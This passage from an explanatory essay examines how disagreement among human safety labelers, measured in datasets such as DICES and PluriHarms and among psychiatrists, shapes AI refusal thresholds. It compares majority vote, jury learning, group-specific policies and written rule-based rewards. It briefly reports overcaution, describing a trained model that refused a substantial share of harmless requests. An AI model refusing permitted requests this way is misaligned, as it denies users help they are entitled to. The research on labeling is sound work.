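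The method assumes that the learner knows every teacher's β and that they all share one reward function. It would therefore treat a cautious labeler's disagreement with a permissive one as a mistake by one of them. A follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), also models differences in expertise and cost, and lets the learner decide when to ask as well as whom.

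When labelers' values differ, choosing whom to ask also affects whose values count. If the forty cautious labelers supplied half of the comparisons in the original example, the answer would win 50% of all comparisons, and the pooled difference in scores would fall from 0.41 to 0.

### What safety labelers disagree about

Researchers can measure how much real labelers disagree only if many people judge the same items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations in which people tried to provoke an early chatbot into unsafe responses. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and race, each judged the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. For another part, 173 people in the US and India judged 990 conversations,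 with 60 to 70 people judging each one.

The researchers removed 19 of the 123 labelers for poor work. The rest rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% of the time and unsure 6% of the time. A safety expert had labeled each of the 350 conversations, and other experts had checked the label. The labelers' majority rating differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations, with the majority choosing safe and the expert unsafe on 30%, and the reverse on 4%. These experts also write the company's guidelines, so the labelers were more permissive than the company's standard but not necessarily wrong.

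Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed who disagreed with whom about whether chatbot conversations were safe. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of 104 labelers, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black labelers, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White labelers.

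Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect in either part of the dataset after controlling for other characteristics. Combinations mattered more. For example, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White labelers to call one safe. The paper reports that older labelers rated fewer conversations as safe, although one graph's caption gives the opposite direction.

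A statistical model that used only the identity of the labeler and the conversation explained 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the round of data collection raised this to 60%. A company that can identify its labelers would therefore gain little from also knowing their demographic groups.

Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with others as one sign of an unreliable labeler. They checked each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone, but an automatic version of this filter could remove honest labelers with unusual thresholds.

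More recent work also finds that individuals differ in ways that demographics don't predict well. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the US rated how harmful 150 requests were on a scale from 0 to 100, with most of the requests deliberately borderline. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained 27%.

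When GPT-5 received 100 of a person's own ratings as examples, its predictions of that person's ratings for the other 50 requests were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 26 points when the examples were group averages. Some of this improvement may come from learning how the person uses the scale rather than what they think is dangerous.

Experts also disagree about how to rate responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales, after training together for 90 minutes. Differences between the responses accounted for only about 27% of the variation in scores. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of cases and a lower one in 15%.

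The largest disagreement was over whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. C would give a high score only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help. C's score hardly depended on A's. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A had given a 4, which the paper emphasizes, but also to 92% of all responses.

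A nearly constant score like this matters little when engineers only compare two responses, because it lowers both by nearly the same amount. It matters much more if they average the scores and reject everything below a fixed cutoff. The paper doesn't make clear whether C was strict on the scales for potential harm. C gave the highest scores there, but the paper says in one place that 5 is the best score and in another that higher scores mean more harm.

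Disagreement isn't always this large. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people and a language model label 1,050 pairs of requests and responses as harmful or safe. All three agreed on 90% of them. Most disagreements were over safe responses to malicious requests. Much of such a dataset probably consists of clear cases, whereas Li and colleagues looked for borderline ones.

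Many safety studies ask labelers only about danger, although refusing also has drawbacks. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained a model on safety preferences and found that it often refused toxic requests but also refused a substantial share of harmless ones. Using labels from a different source changed its refusal rate on toxic requests by only 0.24 percentage points, which could be chance. The labeling form for *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset meant to reduce needless refusals, has labelers judge whether a blanket refusal would miss a chance to help the user or explain the risk. Labelers who answer that question may set a different threshold for refusal than those asked only whether something is unsafe.

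### Majority vote

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to give each item the label most labelers chose. If labelers differ only in their thresholds, the model learns the median labeler's threshold. In the example of the hundred labelers, it learns to answer, and on the DICES conversations it would learn a more permissive standard than the experts'.

The main objection to majority voting is that it can discard a minority's correct labels along with careless ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on clinical AI, argues that strong disagreement can point to a hazard that only some of the experts caught.

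A defender of voting could reply that it limits the influence of any one careless or extreme labeler and makes little difference on the many items where people agree. A company can also change the cutoff. If a third of the labelers were enough to mark a response as unsafe, the forty cautious labelers would prevail. But someone has to choose the cutoff, which then determines how cautious the model is.

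### A model of each labeler

An alternative is to keep the labelers separate until the end. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict how each labeler would judge a new item. An engineer then chooses the makeup of the jury, for example by reserving half the seats for a particular group. The system repeatedly draws labelers to fill the seats, averages their predicted scores each time, and takes the median of the averages.

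The model's caution then depends on who is on the jury. Suppose cautious labelers would rate a request's danger at 8 out of 10, permissive ones would rate it at 3, and the chatbot refuses when the jury's average is above 5. If three of 12 jurors are cautious, the average is 4.25 and the chatbot answers. If six are cautious, the average is 5.5 and it refuses.

With jury learning, engineers can choose a jury that gives the result they want, but the choice is at least explicit, and other people can question it. Pooled training also favors some people's judgments, because whoever labels the most has the most influence.

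The predictions may also be wrong. Even with 100 examples per person, the predictions in Li and colleagues' test were off by an average of about 20 points out of 100. A model of a labeler can reproduce that person's carelessness too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the PluriHarms ratings to measure how inconsistent individual labelers are.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes checking whether a labeler's higher scores go with a higher chance of a severe violation. Strict labelers can pass this check, but not by giving high scores at random. Like sensitivity in signal detection theory, it measures a labeler's judgment separately from their threshold.

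### A separate policy for each group

When two equally large groups of users want different responses, a chatbot that chooses the same way for everyone satisfies half of the users on average. If it can tell which group a user belongs to, it can satisfy all of them.

Training a separate model for each group works only if the groups don't overlap. Someone can be young, a nurse and a parent, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a way to train one policy for all the groups from a single comparison per person. With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues established for the population as a whole. The error for each group depends on how many labelers belong to it, so a group a tenth the size needs about ten times as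 many labelers overall.

One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons based on those ratings. For the worst-off group, the best single choice would have been 8% better than what the method delivered, compared with 28% better than what was delivered by NLHF, which treats everyone alike.

This approach gives each group roughly its own level of caution, but it helps only if group membership predicts what people want. If every age group contained sixty permissive people for every forty cautious ones, separate policies for each age group would be identical. The weak effects of personal traits in PluriHarms suggest that this problem could be common with safety labels.

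The most serious objection is that coffee affects only the person who drinks it, while instructions for making a weapon endanger other people. Brodkey and colleagues measure benefit only to the users, so a permissive group could get a policy that puts everyone else at risk.

They require every group's policy to stay within a set distance of a common reference policy, but this is weak protection against rare dangers. If the limit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times could appear in up to 9.5% of responses. It would be better to rule out answers that endanger others for every group and let groups differ only on risks to the user, though someone would still have to decide which answers to rule out.

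### A written standard

A company can also replace individual judgment with rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that starts with a written policy on which requests the model should refuse and how. For requests the model should refuse outright, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It deducts a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and gives 1 point to any refusal that contains forbidden content.

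Software breaks such rules into simple true-or-false statements about a response, and a reward function computes a safety score from which statements are true. The total reward is this score plus the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. If the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 5 and a refusal 1, the safety score has to favor the refusal by more than 4 for the refusal to get the higher total. The safety score is therefore fitted so that the total ranks responses in the order the rules give.

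The model's caution then comes mainly from the people who wrote the policy. A one-sentence rule could settle the psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers, and all three could apply it the same way, but it would have to adopt A's standard, C's or a new one. Critics can object that this hides the disagreement instead of resolving it, and lets a few employees decide. Supporters can reply that people outside the team can read a published rule and argue for a different one, whereas nobody can read a threshold in a pooled reward model.

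Written rules also leave room for judgment. In *FIGS* (2026), trained labelers used written rules to score chatbots on a four-point scale for sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them). Pairs of labelers gave the same score only a little over half the time, though their scores were within one point in 92% of cases. When they agreed on the score, they also largely agreed on which rules the chatbot had broken. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how serious the violations were.

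Discussion can narrow such gaps. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), the researchers flagged examples on which two clinicians' severity scores differed by more than one point. They settled simple clarifications themselves and asked the clinicians to discuss the cases that required clinical judgment. They updated the written guide when a discussion revealed a situation it didn't cover. The clinicians reached agreement on most of the examples they discussed, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the few that remained.
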